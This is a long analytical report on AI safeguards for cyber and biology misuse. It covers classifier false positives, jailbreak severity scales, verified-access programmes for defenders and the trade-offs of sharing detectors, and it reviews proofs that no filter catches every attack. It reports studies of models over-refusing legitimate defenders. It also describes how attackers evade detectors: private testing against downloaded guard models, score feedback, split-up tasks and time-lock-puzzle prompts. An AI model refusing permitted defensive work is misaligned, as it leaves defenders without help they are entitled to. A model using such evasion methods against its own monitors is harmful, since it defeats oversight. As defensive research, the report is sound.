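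The 85% is the fall in fallbacks, so 1,000 a day before the change would now be about 150. It isn't a false positive rate, which also depends on how many harmless biology questions people ask. If the new classifier still blocks every dangerous request that the old one did, false positives fell by at least 85%. But if it misses more dangerous requests, those misses also count towards the 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally blocks harmful requests and dual-use research, but it hasn't published a detection rate.

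The fall could come from a higher threshold or from a classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic says its classifier got better at this, and the detailed new policy makes that plausible. But Anthropic also says the boundary moved to allow more requests, and the published figure doesn't separate the two effects.

The improvement would have helped patients asking about blood tests, but it did little for professional biologists. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to the weaker Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

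### Scoring how serious a bypass is

In June, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to describe what Amazon had found. Amodei called the bypass narrow, and officials called it dangerous. Both could have been right, because a narrow bypass can still give access to one very harmful capability. Anthropic has since proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

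The score has four parts:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find out about the technique.

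If $G$, $R$, $E$ and $D$ are the scores for these, in that order, the first estimate of the level is:

$$\text{level} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } G = 0 \\ \text{the band containing } G + R + E + D & \text{if } G > 0 \end{cases}$$

Without the separate rule for $G = 0$, an easy, well-known technique would get a high total even if it gave attackers nothing new. Reviewers can raise the level afterwards but can't lower it. For example, they might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix it.

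Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would be serious because it would give an attacker a new way into a huge number of systems. The same jailbreak today would have zero capability gain and be rated CJS-0, because the flaw is well known and an attacker could find it with any scanner instead of the model.

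On this scale, Amazon's bypass would be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that it gave attackers nothing new, regardless of its ease of use and the wide press coverage. If the officials were right about dangerous capabilities, the ease of use and press coverage would raise the level. The scale shows that the two sides needed to test the capability gain, but it can't settle their disagreement unless someone they both trust measures it. It would be unwise to leave that to the developer alone, because a zero for capability gain ends the scoring.

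In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, also for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The draft has four very similar components, each scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the lowest and highest scores for each component.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
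| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Attacks comparable to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without being redesigned |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

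The first two components measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the others can raise or lower it. A zero means that ordinary security procedures are enough to deal with the jailbreak, not that a developer should ignore it.

As Tom's Hardware describes them, the two ends of the capability gain range seem to use different comparisons. A jailbreak that removed all of a weak model's safeguards would seem to score 3, because it would match that model without safeguards, but also 0, because it would offer nothing beyond existing tools. The 0 presumably takes precedence, since the Forum considers jailbreaks that offer nothing new to be outside the purpose of the ratings. The Forum may still clarify this, as it is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before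 then.

### What a severity score adds to a success rate

An attack success rate doesn't measure what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. Suppose one jailbreak works 90% of the time but only gets help with a debugging task that any free model would do. Another works 5% of the time but gets expert help with many kinds of attack. The second is far more dangerous. If attempts are independent, someone who tries it 50 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

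Severity scores can also help a developer decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws. Anthropic has opened a programme for outsiders to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It promises to begin deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks.

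Developers still need success rates to judge whether a fix works and how reliable a jailbreak is. They also need to measure how the fix affects honest users, which neither scale includes among its four components. A developer could give a jailbreak the lowest possible score and still respond with a classifier that interrupts thousands of programmers a day.

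## Giving defenders the capability that is blocked for others

A developer can avoid interrupting security staff by switching off the relevant classifiers for people it has vetted. It then has to decide who may use a model that will help with attacks, and who may have the detectors and the knowledge of attacks used to build them. The two groups can differ because an unblocked model can write an exploit, whereas most detectors only label text.

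### One model, two releases

The vetted organisations that received Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, were members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic started the programme in April 2026 so that organisations responsible for important software could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Glasswing had about 200 members by the time they received Mythos 5, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

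Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity classifiers for those members. It planned to lift the biology and chemistry classifiers for selected biologists while keeping the cybersecurity ones on. Unblocking one subject at a time limits what a dishonest partner, or someone who hacks an honest one, can do with the model.

With the classifiers set to block, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of exploitation and other attack skills, though nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests. The classifiers reduce performance much less on other work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* covers a later pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which also share one underlying model. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

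At launch, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions fell back to the weaker model, but that average doesn't measure how often this happened to security staff. Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, quotes two security professionals. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force complained that Fable wouldn't even read a blog post about security, and Matt Suiche said that asking it to write secure code was enough to trigger a fallback. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5.

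### How often models refuse defenders

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often AI models refuse to help defenders. They used 2,390 prompts from students defending live computer systems against professional attackers in an American competition. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These figures include vague, unhelpful answers.

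Refusals were most common in some of the most important work. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but no requests to analyse logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role, and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate for those prompts fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that fall may be chance, because a model that refuses a request once won't always refuse it again. The models refused 50% of prompts that had both an authorisation statement and attack vocabulary, but judging by the published rates, there were only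 about ten of these.

Campbell and colleagues consider this a failure to take authorisation into account. However, anyone can type that they are authorised, and attackers have a strong reason to. Suppose 100 of 100,000 security requests come from attackers, and half of the attackers claim authorisation, compared with 6% of honest users (roughly the share in the competition). About 50 of the 6,044 claims then come from attackers, so the claim raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 0.8%. A detector would therefore be correct to rate requests that claim authorisation as more likely to be attacks, even though more than 99% of them come from honest users.

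The best argument for trusted-access programmes is that a check outside the conversation changes this. If half of the honest users pass an identity check but only one of the 100 attackers does, a request from an account that passed has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being an attack.

The three models date from 2024, and other evidence suggests the opposite. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found no lasting refusals in 400 runs of authorised security testing, and its researchers withdrew an earlier 42% refusal rate after finding they had counted server failures as refusals. Still, defenders were complaining about newer models in August, when Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them faced high refusal rates across leading models.

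*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by its content instead of its stated purpose. The developer would estimate how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how harmful that attack could be, how much the answer would help defenders, how often honest users ask for it and how technically complex it is. This approach removes the incentive to lie about authorisation, but it can't distinguish an attacker from a defender who needs the same answer.

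Agents make the problem harder because they may need to find out for themselves whether a test is allowed. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) includes tasks that direct agents to investigate real websites without permission, such as an airport's parking page and an electricity grid operator's login page. It measures whether the agents look for context and refuse. They never carry out an attack, but a detailed plan could help someone who does.

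### Who qualifies for an unblocked model

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that relax safeguards for users they have verified. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels since October 2026, and OpenAI's Daybreak has two. The table shows the rules in late 2026.

| Level | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business check |
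| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Evidence of security work, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Review with the US government, up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting vulnerabilities | Identity and trust checks, plus a physical security key for individuals |
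| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations, with a few exceptions | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Separate approval and stronger verification |

Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, stay forbidden at every level.

OpenAI's rules depend on the model as well as the user. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's critical level of cyber capability, and that Daybreak customers got it first. Ordinary customers can now use Astra for work such as reviewing and repairing code, but with the standard safeguards. OpenAI keeps those safeguards on for Daybreak Blue users and relaxes them only for Daybreak Red users. Red also includes the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber,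 but the newer GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. A defender with Blue access therefore has to choose between Astra and a less capable model that refuses less.

### What the companies check and record

It's much easier to check who someone is than what they intend to do. An individual applying to Anthropic for access shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must also show that the company has a real security programme and supply evidence such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report.

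The team must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic still relies on the applicant's word for this, and its published process doesn't include asking each target's owner. OpenAI likewise requires users to have permission for every system they test. A dishonest employee of an approved company could pass all these checks, so Anthropic and OpenAI still need to monitor approved users.

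AI companies also need to make sure that the person using an approved account is the one they vetted. In one case described earlier, an activist ran a hacking campaign with stolen API keys. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December. OpenAI keeps its normal safeguards on until an approved user or administrator switches to the relaxed ones.

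Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default. It promises to use them only for safety, to log every time an employee looks at them, and to delete them afterwards in almost all cases. Customers who already have an exemption can use the programme internally without this retention, and Anthropic is developing a system to run automated checks on records in the customer's own storage. At OpenAI, Daybreak approval doesn't exempt customers from data retention, and they have to arrange an exemption separately.

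Data retention is especially awkward for defenders. A company investigating a break-in may be handling stolen passwords and details of unfixed flaws, and it has good reason not to leave them on someone else's servers.

### Who is left out

Independent researchers can get only Anthropic's lowest level of access, and they can't apply for Daybreak Red. Many of them look for flaws for rewards, and may need to demonstrate an attack before a company takes a flaw seriously. Defense Access should help them confirm that a flaw exists, but writing exploits requires the next level up.

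Small testing firms have a better chance. Anthropic accepts one piece of evidence in the firm's own name, such as recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Without that, a firm needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. A mediocre firm with the right documents might therefore qualify before a skilled tester who started a firm last month.

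Mistakes in the checks can also exclude people. In August 2026, OpenAI offered no appeal or second attempt to someone who failed Daybreak verification, and its support staff couldn't explain the result. It had also removed some individuals' access because of an error in its process and invited them to reapply. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. This seems much fairer, and it shouldn't help attackers much if the evidence is hard to fake.

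Neither company's guide lists citizenship as a requirement, and before the June suspension Anthropic had extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. But the June order showed that the US government can cut off foreign users at short notice, and US organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. The government also helps review every application for Specialized Access. A foreign electricity company can therefore apply, but its access to the strongest defensive tools may depend on the US government.

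Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities. Anthropic also sells its own security scanner, so it chooses which other security companies may build on the model its scanner uses. If Anthropic published its acceptance rates by country and organisation size, that would help outsiders judge whether it chooses fairly.

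More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the June restrictions, arguing that defenders need these tools to fix flaws before adversaries find them. They also say that Chinese models anyone can download are only months behind the best American ones. Jeff Crume, an engineer quoted in IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, similarly notes that some developers will add safeguards and others won't. If so, blocking delays attackers by a few months. That delay can be very valuable, but only if defenders can use the best tools in the meantime, so a strict block for the public makes a generous access programme for defenders more important.

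### Giving out the results but not the model

Some defenders don't need to use the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of vulnerabilities with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos 5 to turn one of those vulnerabilities into an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside their products in the same way.

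This arrangement reaches many people who would never qualify for direct access, such as a hospital's small IT team. It doesn't remove the risk completely, because a list of flaws in widely used open-source software would also help an attacker, and anyone can copy that software. Anthropic intends the scanner for code that customers own, so the protection depends partly on how well Anthropic enforces that limit. The arrangement also doesn't help with work that requires back-and-forth, like investigating an intrusion while it is happening.

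### Four ways a detector can help attackers

Detectors are less dangerous to share than unblocked models, but sharing them still carries some risk. The most direct risk comes from the training data, because a good set of examples is also a collection of attacks. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were trained partly on generated jailbreaks and harmful answers, and someone who obtained those examples could try them on other companies' models. A developer can avoid most of this risk by releasing only the finished detector, or the written policy behind it, and sharing the examples privately with other developers who need them.

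The ability to recognise attacks also overlaps with the ability to write them. Language models can already produce working jailbreaks without human help. A developer that builds an automated attacker to improve its detector has built a tool that criminals would want. But it can release the detector without the attacker, and a small classifier that returns only a score can't write attacks.

The developer can also run its automated attacker against its own model before outsiders attack it. Google trained its model on automatically generated injections, which more than halved the average success rate of the best new ones, though many still worked. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with an automated red-teamer that had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could start again when blocked. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models, but most of the tasks were simple.

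The most serious risk from a downloadable detector is that attackers can test against it privately. Suppose an attacker needs 2,000 attempts to find wording that gets past a detector, and a company bans accounts after 20 flags. The attacker would need about 100 accounts and would leave a long record of flagged attempts. With a downloaded copy, the attacker can make all 2,000 attempts on their own computer, where rate limits and account monitoring have no effect.

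How much a copy of the detector helps an attacker depends on how closely it matches the company's version. If one in five wordings that pass the copy also pass the company's version, the attacker needs about five live attempts on average. If the company has retrained its version and only one in 50 gets through, the attacker needs about 50, enough to get two accounts banned. A company that downloads a guard model should therefore train it further on its own data. It could also combine the model with a probe, which an attacker can't test without access to the protected model.

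Outsiders can still look for weaknesses in a private detector, and the developer can pay them to report what they find. Participants in Fable 5's bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours before the launch, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

Explanations can also help attackers. If a detector returns a numerical score, an attacker can see when a rewording has brought a blocked request closer to approval. A simple notice that the request was blocked reveals less, and naming the general subject helps honest users without revealing which words mattered. A support team could give more detailed explanations to users whose identity the company has checked. OpenAI already asks Daybreak customers to report unexpected blocks to its support staff and describe the task.

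Retraining limits the damage from all four risks, but its speed varies. Anthropic had a retrained cybersecurity classifier in place less than three weeks after the suspension, but its revised biology classifier took about two months from launch. If a detector is downloadable, its developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it.

### What smaller developers gain from open guard models

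A small company that builds a chatbot can't devote thousands of hours to red-teaming or generate a large set of attacks. Meta, Alibaba's Qwen team and IBM have released free detectors: Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian. Without them, many such companies would have to write their own prompted classifier or rely on the model's refusals. A free detector with a known weakness is usually better than none, since most people who ask for harmful content don't test their wording in private first.

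Releasing a detector openly also lets others improve it. The researchers who proposed keeping a buffer of each user's suspicious requests trained Llama Guard 3 further and made it much more accurate. They could do this only because Meta lets people download the model.

Outsiders can find weaknesses in the same way. DecompBench, for example, showed that these guard models miss nearly all the steps in split-up attacks. That result could encourage attackers to split their tasks, but the technique was already public, and companies using these models needed to know not to rely on them to catch these attacks.

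The benefit is smaller for a large developer with its own detectors and data. Publishing the classifier that protects a model like Mythos 5 would give attackers an exact copy to practise on, and few other companies have a model that needs such a classifier. A general guard model and a specialised classifier for dangerous capabilities therefore call for different decisions about publication.

### When sharing favours defenders

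Anthropic points out that security experts have long supported responsibly disclosing software flaws to the public, because defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers do. It also acknowledges that attackers sometimes build exploits from the reports or the fixes. The same argument can apply to jailbreaks and other attacks on AI systems, depending on how many attackers already know the attack and how quickly and widely defenders can respond.

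Suppose an attack would otherwise stay useful for $T$ days, and a share $k$ of attackers already know it. If a developer publishes it, all the others learn it at once, but after $d$ days a share $f$ of the exposed services install a fix. Assuming nobody would have fixed the problem otherwise, publishing reduces the total exposure when:

$$k > 1 - f\left(1 - \frac{d}{T}\right)$$

The table uses invented figures, with $T = 100$ days. Exposure is a percentage of the worst case, in which every attacker knows the attack for all 100 days and nobody fixes it. In the last column, the developer tells only defenders at first, and attackers learn of the attack when the fix comes out.

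| Situation | Keep it secret | Publish at once | Tell defenders first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of attackers know it, 90% of services install a fix after 10 days | 30 | 19 | 12 |
| Only 10% of attackers know it | 10 | 19 | 10 |
| The fix takes 30 days | 30 | 37 | 16 |
| Only half of services install the fix | 30 | 55 | 48 |

Publishing works in the first situation because many attackers already know the attack and most defenders can act on the information quickly. If either condition changes, immediate publication is worse than secrecy. When every attacker already knows the attack, publishing gives them nothing new, and any fix that results is a gain. The decision to share detectors for old, well-documented jailbreaks is therefore easy.

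In every row, telling defenders first is at least as good as publishing immediately, and it helps most when the fix is slow. But it requires a trustworthy group of recipients, and a developer that is too selective will leave some services exposed when the attack becomes public. This is another reason to include small and foreign companies.

When few services install a fix, secrecy works better than either kind of sharing. Defenders can change that by making fixes easier to deploy. A company that runs its own detector can update it for all its users at once, whereas open-source software often depends on volunteers to repair it and on thousands of organisations to install the repair. Anthropic has committed $35 million in credits for its models to help secure such software, partly by automating some repairs. A jailbreak may have no complete fix, because a retrained detector can block the published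 wording but miss a variation. In that case, $f$ stays low however quickly companies respond.

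## Proofs that no filter catches everything

A retrained detector can block one wording of an attack and still miss the next. Some researchers have tried to prove that every filter (a detector that blocks what it flags) will miss at least one attack. Three of these arguments use quite different mathematics, and the proofs vary a lot in how well they support the conclusion.

### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

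Vassilev (2026) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published in IEEE Security & Privacy, that every finite set of guardrails has some prompt that defeats it. His employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced this as a mathematical proof in June 2026. The press repeated the claim in its strongest form, as in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

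In the December 2025 preprint of the article, Vassilev starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which says roughly that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. He uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. For a string of text $x$ and a number $n$, consider the claim "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". This claim is true for infinitely many strings, because only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer and each outputs at most one string. But once $n$ is large enough, a checker that accepts only true claims can't verify the claim for any string.

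To see why, suppose a program searches through all strings and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the claim for some $x$, and then outputs that $x$. Only the part of the program that stores $n$ depends on $n$, and it takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. If the rest is 10,000 bits and $n$ is 1,000,000, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long. If the checker accepted a proof, this program would output a string that had been proved impossible for any program of a million bits or fewer to output. That is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof and the search runs forever.

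Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from his argument. He considers a prompt that the developer's policy forbids and shows that there is a truth about it that no checker can verify. But that truth is about the length of programs that output the prompt, which a filter doesn't need to know. Suppose someone sends a plain request for bomb-making instructions followed by a million random letters. No checker could prove that only a very long program outputs that exact text, but a filter could block it after reading the first line.

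The theorem applies even to a filter that blocks every prompt. Nothing gets past such a filter, so the theorem can't guarantee a bypass. The proof also relies on a search through all the forbidden prompts, which assumes that a program can already identify them.

Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which limit prompt length. In this version, the claim about program length may be false for every forbidden prompt, since a program slightly longer than a prompt can print it. The paper counts the checker's failure to prove a false claim as satisfying the theorem.

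He also argues informally that guardrails are finite while language is endlessly ambiguous. Ambiguity is a real problem for filters, but finiteness isn't, because a single rule, such as a ban on prompts longer than 100 words, can cover infinitely many prompts. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Gödel's theorem more carefully, as a historical analogy, and says that its own results don't follow from the theorem.

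Vassilev's conclusion may still be true of every filter that lets a model be useful. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, which is better evidence for the conclusion than the proof is.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that there are language models that no fast prompt filter can protect. They require a filter to accept ordinary prompts with high probability, so one that blocks everything does not count.

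The proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would make the model unnecessary, and that someone would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. The assumption about speed also fits most deployed detectors, which developers keep small to save money.

The proof also relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic way to hide a message so that anyone can read it, but only after a set amount of computation. The attacker can create such a puzzle quickly. The model has enough time to solve it and follow the hidden request. The filter doesn't, and can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. The puzzle that Ball and colleagues use requires computing

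$$f(n, r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers, $r$ is a random number and "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. Without the primes, the only known way is to square $r$, square the result, and so on $t$ times. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring needs the previous result.

Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes $p$ and $q$ and can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. For example, if $r = 2$, $t = 10$ and $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, squaring $r$ ten times modulo $n$ gives 16. With the shortcut, dividing $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by $6 \times 10 = 60$ leaves 4, and $2^4$ is also 16. A real puzzle would use very large primes and a very large $t$, so the shortcut would save nearly all the computation.

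The theorem assumes that solving the puzzle without the primes is slow. Nobody has proved this, but most results in cryptography also depend on unproven assumptions. A quantum computer could solve this puzzle quickly, though researchers have built others that might resist one. These assumptions are reasonable, and there are stronger objections to applying the result in practice.

A better objection is that the theorem shows such models exist, but not that Claude or Gemini is one. Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for a hidden puzzle in its prompt, solves it and obeys the result. They concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. In 2016 an attacker used such a weakness to steal over $60 million from a program on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. An agent that can run code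 could probably solve such puzzles more easily than a model working alone, but the solution might then appear in the agent's tool results, where a monitor could read it.

Ball and colleagues prove a stronger result for models that share a secret key with the attacker. In that case, even a filter with far more computing power than the model fails. This matters to a company using a model that someone has tampered with, but it doesn't apply when a stranger tries to jailbreak an ordinary model.

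They also prove a result about filtering answers, which again holds for filters more powerful than the model. Here the harm depends on a puzzle hidden in the answer that would take too long for either the model or the filter to solve. If the puzzle hid instructions, an attacker generally couldn't read them either. The result is therefore more relevant to advice whose effects are hard to foresee, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers, than to a recipe for a nerve agent, which an expert can recognise.

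### Programs whose behaviour no filter can predict

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ask whether a filter can judge what a model's output means. They begin with outputs that are computer programs. By Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can determine for every program whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. So no filter can correctly sort every program into harmful and harmless.

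*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In the example, a program checks even numbers one by one and does something forbidden only if it finds a counterexample. The program is safe only if the conjecture is true, so certifying it as safe would mean proving the conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to do for centuries. Running the program for long enough would expose any violation, but a million safe steps don't prove that the next one is safe.

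Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle inputs of limited length, so the problem is solvable in principle but often not in practice. Pérez-Acle proves that if a rule covers only a program's first $T$ steps, a checker can always reach the right answer, but on some programs it needs nearly as much computation as running all $T$ steps. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) extends this kind of result to agents that write and run programs. With limits on memory and running time, predicting whether an agent is safe becomes possible but is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems take impractically long in the worst case. The paper also shows that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together.

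These proofs concern the hardest cases. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes mainly from programs designed to cause it. This is only partly reassuring, because attackers design their programs.

But a filter can be safe without classifying every program correctly, because it can refuse any program it can't verify. The undecidable cases then become false positives instead of missed attacks. For example, an honest mathematician would be unable to run the Goldbach program. How much this matters depends on how many useful programs the filter can verify, which none of these theorems addresses.

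### Disguised answers and combined answers

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument also applies to ordinary text and outputs of limited length. Any output could be a disguised version of a forbidden one, provided the user knows how to reverse the disguise. A filter that reads only the output therefore can't block every possible disguise without blocking everything.

This assumes that the model can apply any disguise accurately and that the filter doesn't know which one the user chose. The first assumption is doubtful for current models, since Anthropic found that their answers can become much less accurate when disguised. The second is weaker when the detector also reads the user's prompt, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result doesn't apply to systems that judge inputs and outputs together.

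They also argue that users can combine permitted answers into a forbidden one, as in a decomposition attack. In the extreme case, a model allowed only two answers could still leak any text, because each answer carries one bit of information. A text of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 8,000 answers. The attack would work only if the model produced the same forbidden text internally every time and the developer overlooked thousands of very strange conversations.

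Combining answers helps only someone who knows how they fit together. A model that writes out the alphabet has supplied every letter of a forbidden recipe, but a user who could put them in the right order would already know the recipe. The risk is greater when an attacker understands the overall task but lacks a few difficult parts. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, instead of relying on a better classifier. The experiments on split tasks support this, since detectors did better when they could connect a user's requests.

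### Detectors that read the model's activations

Ball and colleagues assume that the filter is separate from the model and weaker than it. A probe doesn't fit this assumption, because it reads the results of the model's own computation. A model that solved a hidden puzzle would presumably have to represent the request in its activations to act on it, and a probe might detect it there. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals aren't enough, which is a reason to use probes.

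The point at which a probe reads the activations also matters. Google's probes examined only the user's input, so they could miss a request that the model uncovers while writing its answer. Anthropic's probe keeps scoring as the model writes, so it has a better chance of catching such a request.

Still, a probe that the theorem doesn't cover isn't guaranteed to work. Nobody has proved that every harmful request leaves a pattern that a small classifier can recognise, and Google's chosen probe missed many rewritten attacks. Glukhov and colleagues left such detectors out of their analysis and expected that guarantees for them could be hard to establish.

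### Making a bypass too expensive

A proof that a bypass exists doesn't show how hard the bypass is to find. Every combination lock has a combination that opens it. At one attempt per second, a thief could try every combination of a three-digit lock in 17 minutes, but a 30-digit lock would take far longer than the age of the universe.

Vassilev points out that his proof gives attackers no method for finding a bypass. In the NIST announcement, he says the practical aim is to make finding new bypasses take more resources than attackers have. He recommends that red teams search constantly for new attacks, that developers update their guardrails against each one, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

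A simple model shows how the first two measures work together. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker can expect to spend $c/p$ to find a bypass. If the bypass is worth $v$ a day and works for $d$ days, the search is worthwhile when:

$$\frac{c}{p} < v\,d$$

Suppose an attempt costs $2 and a working bypass is worth $1,000 a day.

| Defence | Chance of success per attempt | Expected cost of a bypass | Value of the bypass | Worth searching? |
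|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little red-teaming, fixed after 60 days | 1 in 500 | $1,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Thorough red-teaming, fixed after 60 days | 1 in 20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Thorough red-teaming, fixed after 10 days | 1 in 20,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | No |

A bypass exists in all three rows. Thorough red-teaming makes it 40 times as expensive to find, but the search is still worthwhile unless the developer also fixes the bypass quickly. Costs vary even more across real systems, where FAR.AI's highest estimate for finding a universal jailbreak was more than 240 times its lowest.

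But if automation cut the cost of an attempt from $2 to 2 cents, the expected cost in the last row would fall to $400 and the search would be worthwhile again. A government or terrorist group might also value a bypass far more than a criminal seeking profit would.

Attackers who can't afford the expected cost of a bypass may still succeed. Someone with $10,000 could make 5,000 attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 20,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 22%. If ten such attackers work separately, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 92%. Vassilev's third measure, limiting the damage, therefore matters even when the expected cost of a bypass is more than any one attacker can spend.
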